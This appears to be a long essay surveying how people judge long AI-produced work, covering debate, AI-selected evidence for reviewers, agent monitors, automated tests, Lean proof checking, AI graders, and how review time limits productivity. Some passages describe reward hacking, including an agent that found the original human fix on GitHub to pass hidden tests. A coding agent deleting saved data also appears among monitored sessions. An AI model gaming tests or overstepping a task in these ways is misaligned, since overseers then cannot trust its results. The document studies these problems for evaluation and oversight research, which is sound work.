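In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. One system defends an answer, the other attacks it, and each earns a reward for winning. If they disagree about the conclusion of a thousand-page report, the critic says which half contains the error, the defender replies, and the critic narrows the search until they are arguing about a single page. This takes ten rounds if each round halves the text. The judge then checks that page and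 the argument that connects it to the conclusion.

Debate can also help with claims that have no quick proof. One example is the claim in the previous section that no selection from a list of eight numbers adds up to 120. No single piece of evidence proves it, but an opponent who wants to win would name a selection that does add up to 120 if there were one, and the judge could check it with a few additions. If a capable opponent can't name one, the judge has good reason to believe the claim. The 2018 paper shows that with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could in principle settle every question in the class PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

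*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, tested whether debate helps human judges when the debaters are imperfect. The judges were given questions about stories they couldn't read. Two AI models that could read the story argued for different answers and quoted from it. Human judges who followed the debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had only the question and the possible answers.

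That is a large improvement, but the task was well suited to debate because the answer was in the text and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. When a conclusion depends on how to weigh a dozen pieces of partial evidence, the debaters may never reach a single page that settles it.

### When an AI chooses what the judge sees

People now have to judge records far longer than a novel. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an AI agent produced 13 million tokens while writing a machine-learning paper. Wu's labelers read novels at about 240 tokens a minute, and at that speed a person would need about 900 hours to read the whole run. Several recent tools therefore use AI to pick out the parts that a person should look at.

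*PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how long human judgment takes when people see only selected evidence. It tests AI judges on questions about online videos, with about 100 hours of video in each of seven subjects. Each question requires evidence from two separate segments, each up to 30 minutes long. For each question, an AI model wrote one correct answer and four wrong ones with increasingly serious visual mistakes, such as a wrong color or gesture, so the researchers knew which answer in any pair was better.

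To check this, three people judged each of 152 pairs. Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Plus model picked out the moments relevant to each part of the question and each sentence of the answers, so the judges didn't watch the segments in full. The website also underlined the differences between the two answers. The median time per judgment was 7 to 11 minutes, depending on the worker, and the whole study took 87 hours. The workers' verdicts matched the intended one 93.0% of the time, and agreement between workers had an alpha of 0.781. The short text comparisons by Gienapp and colleagues reached an alpha of only 0.48 after heavy filtering.

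Watching both segments could have taken an hour, so the selection probably saved most of that time. Its effect on accuracy is harder to judge because no group in the study watched everything. Qwen-3.7-Plus had also helped decide which questions to include, by checking that the video supported the correct answer and that the wrong answers were visibly wrong. If it missed a moment that contradicted the official answer during that check, it could easily miss the same moment when choosing what to show people, who would then confirm its mistake.

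Transect, a tool that Pilditch and colleagues built at the UK's AI Security Institute, lays out an agent's run on a timeline, uses AI models to label what the agent was doing at each point, and links every label to the original text. In the 13-million-token run, only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses, while writing and reviewing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens. A reviewer could hardly have found that pattern by reading excerpts of the transcript.

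A reviewer can check the two labeled outputs by following the links, but can't easily check that the other 578 contained no hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that something didn't happen, because each output gets only one main label and the model may overlook thinking that is spread across many outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 did both the agent's work and the labeling. It gave 82% of outputs the same label on all five tries, but the researchers point out that a consistent label can still be wrong. The tool classified helper agents, which produced about 89% of the tokens, by the main agent's instructions to them rather than by what they did. The case study didn't measure whether Transect makes reviewers faster or more accurate.

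Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, measured how often an AI monitor finds the evidence a person would need. They used 100 real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The monitors received only the record from before the objection, and had to identify the decision the user should check and the evidence for it. In some runs, a program first organized the record into a graph that linked each request to the agent's actions and responses. With the graph, the best monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions.

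Longer records made this harder. Averaged across three monitors, the figure without the graph was 67% on the shortest third of records and 42% on the longest third. The graph raised the latter to 53%. Even with the graph, a person who looked only at the selected evidence would have seen none of the right evidence in nearly half of the longest records. Sun and colleagues also describe five research tasks in which a coding agent told the user about problems that it didn't mention without their tool. In one, validation data, which developers set aside to check a model while they build it, had leaked into training. The examples are encouraging, but they don't show whether people judge better or faster with the tool.

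*From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), raised the question of where helping a reviewer ends and automated judgment begins. A judge who reads only what a model selected has in effect accepted the model's judgment of everything else. As a precaution that adds little work, judges can also read a few randomly chosen stretches of each record. These will rarely reveal the fault in any one record, but over many records they show roughly how often the model's selection misses something important.

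### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that any of these methods is ready for judging whether a new AI system is safe to release, the judgment they care about most. Their doubts deserve attention partly because one of the group, Geoffrey Irving, proposed debate in 2018.

They argue that dividing a hard judgment often leaves smaller judgments that are still hard. For example, researchers might have to decide how much they can learn about the system they want to release from an experiment on a specially built test model. Experts can read everything about the experiment and still disagree. Existing methods depend on one person being able to answer each piece clearly and correctly.

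Even if every piece gets a reasonable answer, someone still has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each give some evidence that a system is safe. Together the papers look convincing, but they may all rest on the same assumption about how AI systems behave.

If each paper has a 30% chance of passing a dangerous system, and the papers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 170,000. If there is also a 5% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and all ten papers would then pass any system, the chance rises to about 1 in 20.

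Judging the papers one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. Each can have a 30% chance of error overall if it is wrong 26% of the time when the assumption is right (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.263 = 0.30). Adding ten more papers with the same assumption would leave the risk at 5%, but adding one equally reliable paper that doesn't share it would cut the risk to 1.5%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to contain the same mistakes more often than human-written ones do, because copies of one model may write them all. Human reviewers also share blind spots. Having an agent select a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's selection.

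### How much easier the pieces have to be

Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the work still helps even when experts disagree, as long as people can judge each piece more accurately than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

Judging sections slightly more accurately than whole reports may not be enough, though. Suppose a report is sound only if all ten of its sections are, and a judge who reads the whole report gets the verdict right 70% of the time. If errors on different sections are independent, a judge who checks them one at a time has to be right about each section 96.5% of the time to have a 70% chance of being right about all ten. At 90% per section, that chance falls to 35%.

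Using small pieces makes it practical for a developer to ask several people about each one. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time, and the chance of getting all ten sections right rises to 75%. That takes thirty short judgments instead of one long one. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, adding the second and third judges helps much less.

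Researchers can test whether the pieces really are easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying each method on tasks that experts can judge easily and non-experts can't, then using the experts' verdicts to measure how much the method helps the non-experts. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them with AI help. Saunders and colleagues ran a small version of this second test in 2022 with their hidden flaws, on passages a few pages long.

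## The view that tests and automated graders should replace most human judgment

Dividing the work and giving judges AI help makes each verdict cheaper, but a person still has to give it. Other researchers would rather have people build automated checks that do most of the judging. If a test takes 20 hours to write and inspect and then scores 100,000 attempts, it takes less than a second of human time per attempt.

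AI has also improved fastest where such checks exist, as Wei's law predicts. The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. On those three, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so developers can use the results as a training reward.

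But Epoch AI had little data on other kinds of work, so it couldn't show that progress there was slower. The measure on which progress didn't speed up also consists of programming tasks that a computer scores. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for those conditions. An automatic check makes fast training possible, but developers still have to train models on that kind of task.

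### Tests

Programmers routinely write tests, which are short programs that run code and compare the result with the right answer. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, reuses tests from real open-source projects. Each task is based on a problem that someone fixed in one of those projects. The AI gets the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, and its solution passes if it satisfies the tests for the human fix.

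In August 2025, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared scoring by automated tests with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its code changes and found none ready to merge (add to the project). They estimated that fixing one would take a person 42 minutes on average.

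Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, and the estimate for those was 26 minutes, a third of the time the work took from scratch. One still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The time estimates are rough, and the reviewers weren't the people who run the projects. Both projects also have stricter standards than much ordinary software.

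METR addressed some of these weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five AI models, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

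Maintainers rejected some of the code for style, but they rejected other code because it didn't fix the problem or broke something else. METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Newer models may do better, but tests that only run the code still can't measure whether people can maintain it.

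Tests can also reject good work. SWE-Bench Pro was meant as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes are hard to interpret.

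Finding the faults took a lot of human judgment. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one, making more than 1,400 reviews. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken. A second review, by AI agents with a researcher making the final call, found 200 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little, which the engineers named as the main fault more than twice as often as the second review did.

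### Proof checking

A proof checker comes closest to working without a human judge. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician writes a proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic assumptions. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics that people have written in Lean.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long. Written versions ran to more than 250,000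 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A mathematician reading 20 pages a day would need about 50 years of working days to read them.

Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed, which match questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

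1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid, and doesn't depend on a bug in the checker.

Computers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard assumptions. A second proof checker, which other programmers had written independently in a different language, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on other machines with the same result. Using several checkers matters because an AI that searches for anything a checker will accept could find a bug instead of a proof,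 and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

Lean can check a proof, but people have to check that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose someone wrote the statement as "every zero with real part greater than 1 has real part 1/2." Lean would accept a short proof of this, because the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 1. The theorem would be true, but it wouldn't prove the hypothesis. An error that makes a statement too easy is usually harder to notice than one that makes it false, because nobody can prove a false statement.

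The statement was safer than most in this case because people had written it before the proof existed and experts had examined it carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib. The release also proved a generalized hypothesis about a wider family of functions, using its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these clause by clause. In two of them, the choice between "greater than" and "at least" determines whether the statement covers real zeros that lie off the line. Rubinstein also published an explanation of why the statements mean what they should.

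So people had to read about twenty lines carefully instead of 250,000 pages. They still don't have an explanation of the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with AI help, had reached 265 pages within two days and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove. The kernel also accepts proofs that are much longer than they need to be. Five days after the release there was a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Mathematicians who want to learn from a proof care about unnecessary length for much the same reasons that maintainers care about tidy code.

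Few other tasks have a definition of success that fits in twenty lines and that every expert accepts. Someone who orders a week of engineering work or a research report usually can't write such a definition. Wentworth's point about contractors applies here, since a full specification can take as long to write as the code.

### AI graders

For work that has no test or formal statement, developers can give an AI model a rubric and have it do the grading. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of doing this. The simplest, putting the whole rubric and the answer into one request, was the most reliable overall. The others were to have a model rewrite the rubric first, to split it into weighted subcriteria, to grade one item at a time, or to let software search for the wording that worked best on synthetic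 examples. The study measured how far each grader's scores were from experts' scores on school essays, biology answers, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and AI replies to harmful requests.

On the essays, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 differed from the experts by an average of about 13% of the scale, or roughly two thirds of a point on a scale of 1 to 6. Three administrative assistants with brief training differed by 16%. Each assistant took about five hours to grade 47 essays, at a cost of $300. GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents, making it about 1,500 times cheaper than the assistants and about 400 times cheaper than people paid at crowdworker rates. These figures leave out the cost of the experts' grades, which are needed to measure the grader's accuracy.

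Grading a long and partly subjective task is harder. Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, had AI agents turn professional design files into working web pages, and three AI judges scored 92 of the runs. The judges' average kappa with each other was 0.46 when they used a rubric written by an AI and 0.60 when they used one written by experienced engineers. The engineers' rubric named events that a judge could find in the record, such as whether the agent set up a file of colors and fonts before building the page. It also had four criteria instead of eight, which may account for some of the difference.

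Good rubrics seem to make AI judges agree with each other more, but that needn't make them more accurate. In this study, a human expert also compared the finished pages. On individual runs, kappa between the expert and the AI judges was 0.08 for scores of the finished page and 0.06 for scores of the process, which is barely better than chance. The AI judges were agreeing about something other than what the expert was judging, although they and the expert did put the same system last overall.

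AI graders agree with experts on research reports almost as often as experts agree with each other, because the experts disagree so much. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts each ranked three reports at a time, taking 45 to 50 minutes per set. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and an AI grader matched the experts on 51.6%. Chance agreement is below 50% because the judges could also declare a tie. The grader did better at ranking whole systems, where errors on single reports can cancel out. Hwang and colleagues recommend using people's overall preferences to check a grader's ranking of systems, but not its verdicts on single reports.

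### Long computer tasks

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) found a way to test AI judges that depends less on human verdicts. People wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Swapping the two recordings produces a convincing failure, in which someone competently finishes the wrong task. For example, the instructions ask for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, coloring it and exporting the file. Reviewers then checked every example. The final set has 1,373 examples, with a median length of 121 steps.

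The team tested eleven AI models as judges. The table shows the error rates of four of them on the harder examples, which were chosen because other AI judges often got them wrong. The last two columns apply those rates to an agent that succeeds on half or a tenth of its attempts.

| Judge | Good work accepted | Bad work rejected | Share of accepted work that is bad, if 1 in 2 attempts succeeds | The same, if 1 in 10 succeeds |
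|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 72% | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 66% | 90% | 14% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 77% | 75% | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 94% | 62% | 29% | 79% |

GPT-5.5 had the best average of the first two columns, 80.9%. It cost about 40 cents per recording, while the first human review of a recording took 1.7 hours. But if only one attempt in ten succeeds, more than half of the work GPT-5.5 accepts is bad. Ordinary failures, such as an agent crashing halfway, should be easier to spot than these near misses. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.6% on the easier examples.

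Unwanted side effects were the hardest faults to identify. GPT-5.5 rejected the work and named the right kind of fault for 78% of critical mistakes but only 24% of side effects. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording of someone doing the requested work and then posting a message to a channel for the whole staff. A judge that looks for the requested work can easily miss additional actions.

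### Checking the grader against people

Developers have no swapped recordings to train most AI graders on, so they measure the graders against human verdicts. A grader's measured quality then depends on how good those verdicts are. Suppose people are right 84% of the time, as 73% agreement would imply if their mistakes are independent. A grader that copied every human verdict, including the mistakes, would agree with people 100% of the time, while one that was right 95% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree with them only 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16). A developer who chose the grader with higher agreement would therefore get the less accurate one.

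How reliable a grader appears also depends on who validates it. Hwang and colleagues had experts judge reports on questions close to their own field, and then on questions the experts had written about topics they knew intimately. The AI grader matched their preferences 65.0% of the time in the first case and 57.3% in the second. The samples were small (60 and 75 pairs), but they suggest that a developer who validates a grader with moderately expert people may overestimate how often it would agree with a specialist.

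### Training hard against an imperfect check

A check that is good enough for measuring a system may not be good enough for training it. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns reward more common, including attempts that earn it by mistake. Suppose a task is too hard for an agent, and the test wrongly passes one attempt in a thousand. If the agent makes 1,000 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The agent then has only false passes to learn from. Random mistakes by the checker do limited harm, because the attempts they reward have little in common. A loophole that works every time is much worse, because the agent will find it during training and keep using it.

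This is usually called reward hacking. In an early case, Stiennon's summaries got worse as the reward model's scores for them rose. The RAND comparison contains a related but smaller example. When software tuned GPT-4.1's grading instructions on synthetic examples, GPT-4.1's average error on replies to harmful requests rose from 10% of the scale to 47%. Dev and colleagues think the tuning fitted the peculiarities of the synthetic examples.

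Agents can also pass tests without doing the work. In METR's 2025 study, the agent couldn't see the tests, but in several runs it found the original human fix on GitHub. METR discarded those runs, and its staff found a few more cases when they read the other runs on the same tasks. The tests would have counted all of these runs as successes. METR warned that training against such scores could make reward hacking worse without making AI much more useful to programmers.

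Proof checkers are much harder to exploit during training than tests or AI graders. If the checker's kernel has no bugs and the formal statement means what it should, a model can pass only by proving the theorem, however strongly training rewards passing.

### The defenders' reply

People who favor automatic checks can reply that human judgment is a poor standard to measure them against. Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, and experts on research reports agreed with each other just over half the time. Few developers can afford an expert with unlimited time. The realistic alternative is often a hurried non-expert, and Dev and colleagues found that a good AI grader does at least as well. They recommend using AI to replace or assist non-expert graders in large evaluations, though their human comparison was only a small pilot.

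Supporters of this view can also argue that the faults METR found are fixable. The agents each had one try at a solution, while human programmers usually get comments and revise. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and it thinks better instructions would solve many of the remaining problems. An AI grader could check documentation and style after tests have checked the code's main functionality. METR wrote in 2025 that if AI judges can give useful rewards for such qualities, the gap between tests and human review is less likely to be a lasting obstacle.

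Automated checks also improve over time, and a repaired test works for every later attempt. OpenAI found that AI models now make faults in tests much easier to detect, and it wants experienced programmers to write new tests from scratch instead of reusing them from old projects. The AI judges in AgentHorizon were a generation behind the best models when the results came out.

These are good arguments for using automatic checks much more widely, and for ordinary software they may be enough. But people still need to judge some of the work in full. To be 95% confident that a grader accepts fewer than 1% of bad attempts, a developer needs about 300 attempts that people have confirmed are bad, and the grader has to reject every one. At 1.7 hours each, the review takes about 510 hours, which is well worthwhile if the grader then scores a million attempts. But training changes the kinds of mistakes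 a system makes, and a grader that caught last month's mistakes may miss the new ones, so the developer has to keep collecting human verdicts throughout training.

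## How long it takes to judge long work

Researchers who collect judgments on long work rarely publish how long each judgment took, and even more rarely publish how long the work took. Calculating a review ratio requires both times. An OpenAI test of office work is the most detailed source for them.

### Professionals judging professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI models on work that people get paid for. They took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations done mostly on a computer, including software developers, lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and the product the professional made in response. An average of five people reviewed each task before it was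 added to the set.

People graded the work on 220 of the tasks. Each grader was a professional from the same occupation, who saw the request, the files and two or more unlabeled products, then ranked the products and explained the ranking. Graders could sometimes guess which product came from an AI, since xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model made three attempts at each task, and three people graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a working year. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

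Two experts who graded the same product agreed 71% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so experts who chose at random between a win, a tie and a loss would agree about 56% of the time.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Agreement between experts was 15 points higher than random choices would produce, while the grader's agreement with them was 10 points higher. The grader agreed with the experts less often when it graded OpenAI's own strongest models, which fits earlier evidence that AI models favor their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a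 full substitute.

### A review ratio of about a quarter

The 220 tasks took a professional an average of 404 minutes each, or nearly seven hours. Grading took 109 minutes, which gives a review ratio of about 27%. At median US wages for each occupation, the work cost $361 and the grading $86, a slightly lower ratio of 24%.

These figures are approximate. OpenAI's software timed the grading, but the professionals reported their own working times, which other experts in the same occupation then checked and corrected. A table in the appendix gives an average working time of 9.49 hours for the same tasks, which would lower the ratio of grading time to working time to 19%.

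Unlike ordinary reviewers, the graders had to read at least two products, which takes longer than reading one, but they usually had a professional's version to compare against, which probably made faults easier to notice. The 109 minutes also covers only the first time an expert graded a task. An expert grading a second attempt already knows the request and the files. If one expert judges many attempts at a task, the average judgment may therefore take well under 27% of the time needed to do the task, much as Wu's labelers saved time by making three comparisons for every passage they read.

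### How review time limits the saving

Suppose a professional lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues give the expected time as

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its work, and H is the time to do the task by hand. The win rate, w, is how often graders preferred the model's work to the professional's, and is used here as a proxy for the chance that the model's work is good enough.

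GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task and had a win rate of 39.0%. If a professional spends 109 minutes reviewing each output and 404 minutes redoing the task in the 61% of cases where GPT-5 doesn't win, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 therefore makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast, although GPT-5 itself works 90 times as fast as a professional.

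The table applies the formula to the four OpenAI models in the study and to two other cases. One uses the 70.9% win-or-tie rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking in *Introducing GPT-5.2* (December 2025). The other is an imaginary model whose work is always good enough. Both cases assume the model takes as long as GPT-5 did.

| Model | Work good enough | Minutes reviewing | Minutes redoing the work | Total minutes | Speed compared with working unaided |
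|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 109 | 354 | 464 | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 109 | 286 | 398 | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 109 | 262 | 373 | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 109 | 246 | 360 | 1.12 times |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, counting ties | 70.9% | 109 | 118 | 231 | 1.75 times |
| Imaginary perfect model | 100% | 109 | 0 | 114 | 3.6 times |

Trying the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H. Since M is tiny, the break-even point is almost exactly the review ratio, R/H. GPT-4o's w was below that point, so professionals would have finished sooner without the model. Even if a model's work were always perfect, professionals who reviewed all of it would be at most about 3.6 times as fast. Halving the review time would nearly double this limit, but making the model faster would hardly change it.

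Letting the model try again doesn't help much, because someone has to review every attempt. A professional who kept asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one was good enough would need 2.6 attempts on average and would work 1.39 times as fast as by hand. With GPT-4o, the professional would need eight attempts and more than 14 hours of reviewing for a task that takes under seven hours by hand.

The formula treats work that lost to a professional's as useless, which is too harsh on the models. Experts who reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work most often called it acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only the bad or catastrophic work, they would redo about 18% of all tasks and average 185 minutes per task, which is 2.2 times as fast as working unaided. Reviewing would take up 59% of that time. Professionals could also fix bad work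 instead of starting again. In METR's 2025 study, reviewers estimated that fixing an agent's code would take about half as long as writing it from scratch.

But the formula also assumes that the reviewer always recognizes bad work, which is hard to believe when experts agreed 71% of the time on a generous measure. About 3% of the losing work was catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. Missing one such case could cost more than the model saves on hundreds of other tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that they left this cost out of their estimates.

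### Whether the ratio changes as tasks get longer

A ratio measured on seven-hour tasks may not hold for month-long ones, and there are reasonable arguments that it would fall and that it would rise. Review time depends largely on how much there is to read, and long tasks don't always produce much. A programmer may spend a week hunting for a bug and fix it by changing one line, which a colleague can check in minutes. A lot of research time also goes into failed attempts, most of which a judge of the final result can skip.

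Longer work tends to have more parts, and the number of ways they can conflict grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs and forty parts make 780, so a judge who checked every pair for compatibility would have about 17 times as many checks to make for four times as many parts. Good design reduces the number of pairs that matter, but a reviewer who wants to rely on the design has to check that it does this.

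In *PaperBench*, an OpenAI test (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubrics contain 8,316 items, or about 416 per paper, and an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. Researchers with doctoral training in machine learning also worked on some of the papers for 48 hours. If grading took 20 to 40 hours, that would be about 40% to 80% of the time they worked. Their best attempts had earned only about 41% of the marks by then, so the full task takes longer than 48 hours, and grading takes a smaller share of that time.

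This ratio looks higher than GDPval's, and the work was longer. But Leike's estimate for conference papers, which take even longer to produce, is about 1%. All three figures involve experts judging skilled work, and the two research examples differ mainly in how thoroughly the experts looked. Conference reviewers read a paper and decide whether it seems good enough, while PaperBench's graders had to check whether each of several hundred pieces of a replication existed and worked.

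These data can't show whether or how the ratio changes as tasks get longer. To find out, researchers would have to time people on the same kind of work at several lengths, ask the same question each time, and check how often the verdicts were right. GDPval covers tasks from half an hour to 100 hours, but its published averages combine tasks of all lengths.

In GDPval, model win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Even if reviewing the output still took 27% as long as doing the task, the models of 2025 would have saved proportionally less time on longer tasks. Once the win rate falls below that review ratio, trying the model first takes longer on average than doing the task without it.

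### Tasks that take more than a day

AI models now do much longer tasks than most in GDPval. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

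When answers are checkable, nobody has to read 27 hours of work to score it. But people will also give models tasks of this length that have no checkable answer. As an illustration only, suppose GDPval's 27% applied to these tasks. One review would take 7.3 hours, most of a working day. If the model succeeded half the time and a person redid the failures, the formula gives 7.3 + 13.5 hours on average, or about 21 hours instead of 27, a saving of less than a quarter.

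If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for another year, it would reach about 270 hours. At the same ratio of review time to task length, a single review would take 73 hours, or nearly two working weeks. A company could run a hundred such tasks overnight, but reviewing the results would take three or four people a full year.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task, and uses rough estimates where nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would change the 27 hours to 12 or 62, and the illustrative review time to 3 or 17 hours.

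METR also included tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models therefore do worst on the work that most needs a person to judge it. The result on philosophical arguments also suggests that AI graders can't yet replace people in that kind of judging.

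### What happened when programmers wrote twice as much

Software companies have the largest record of people judging skilled work. At most of them, a second programmer reviews each pull request before it goes into the product, and the review software logs when the review started and ended. AI has made code much faster to write, so these logs now show how reviewers respond to a sudden increase in the amount of code to review.

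*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached that target after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

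| | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Across the company, the number of pull requests that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did, but the percentage fell because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the company merged the rest with less scrutiny or none.

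Careful review also got slower. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on them but didn't send them back more often. Before the push, 90% of pull requests with written comments were finished within 63 hours of the first saved change. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times came down again mainly because more changes bypassed careful review.

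The company saw no rise in reversions, which are changes that undo an earlier change. Reversions fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and they didn't make up a larger share of a developer's pull requests after the developer started using AI. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature.

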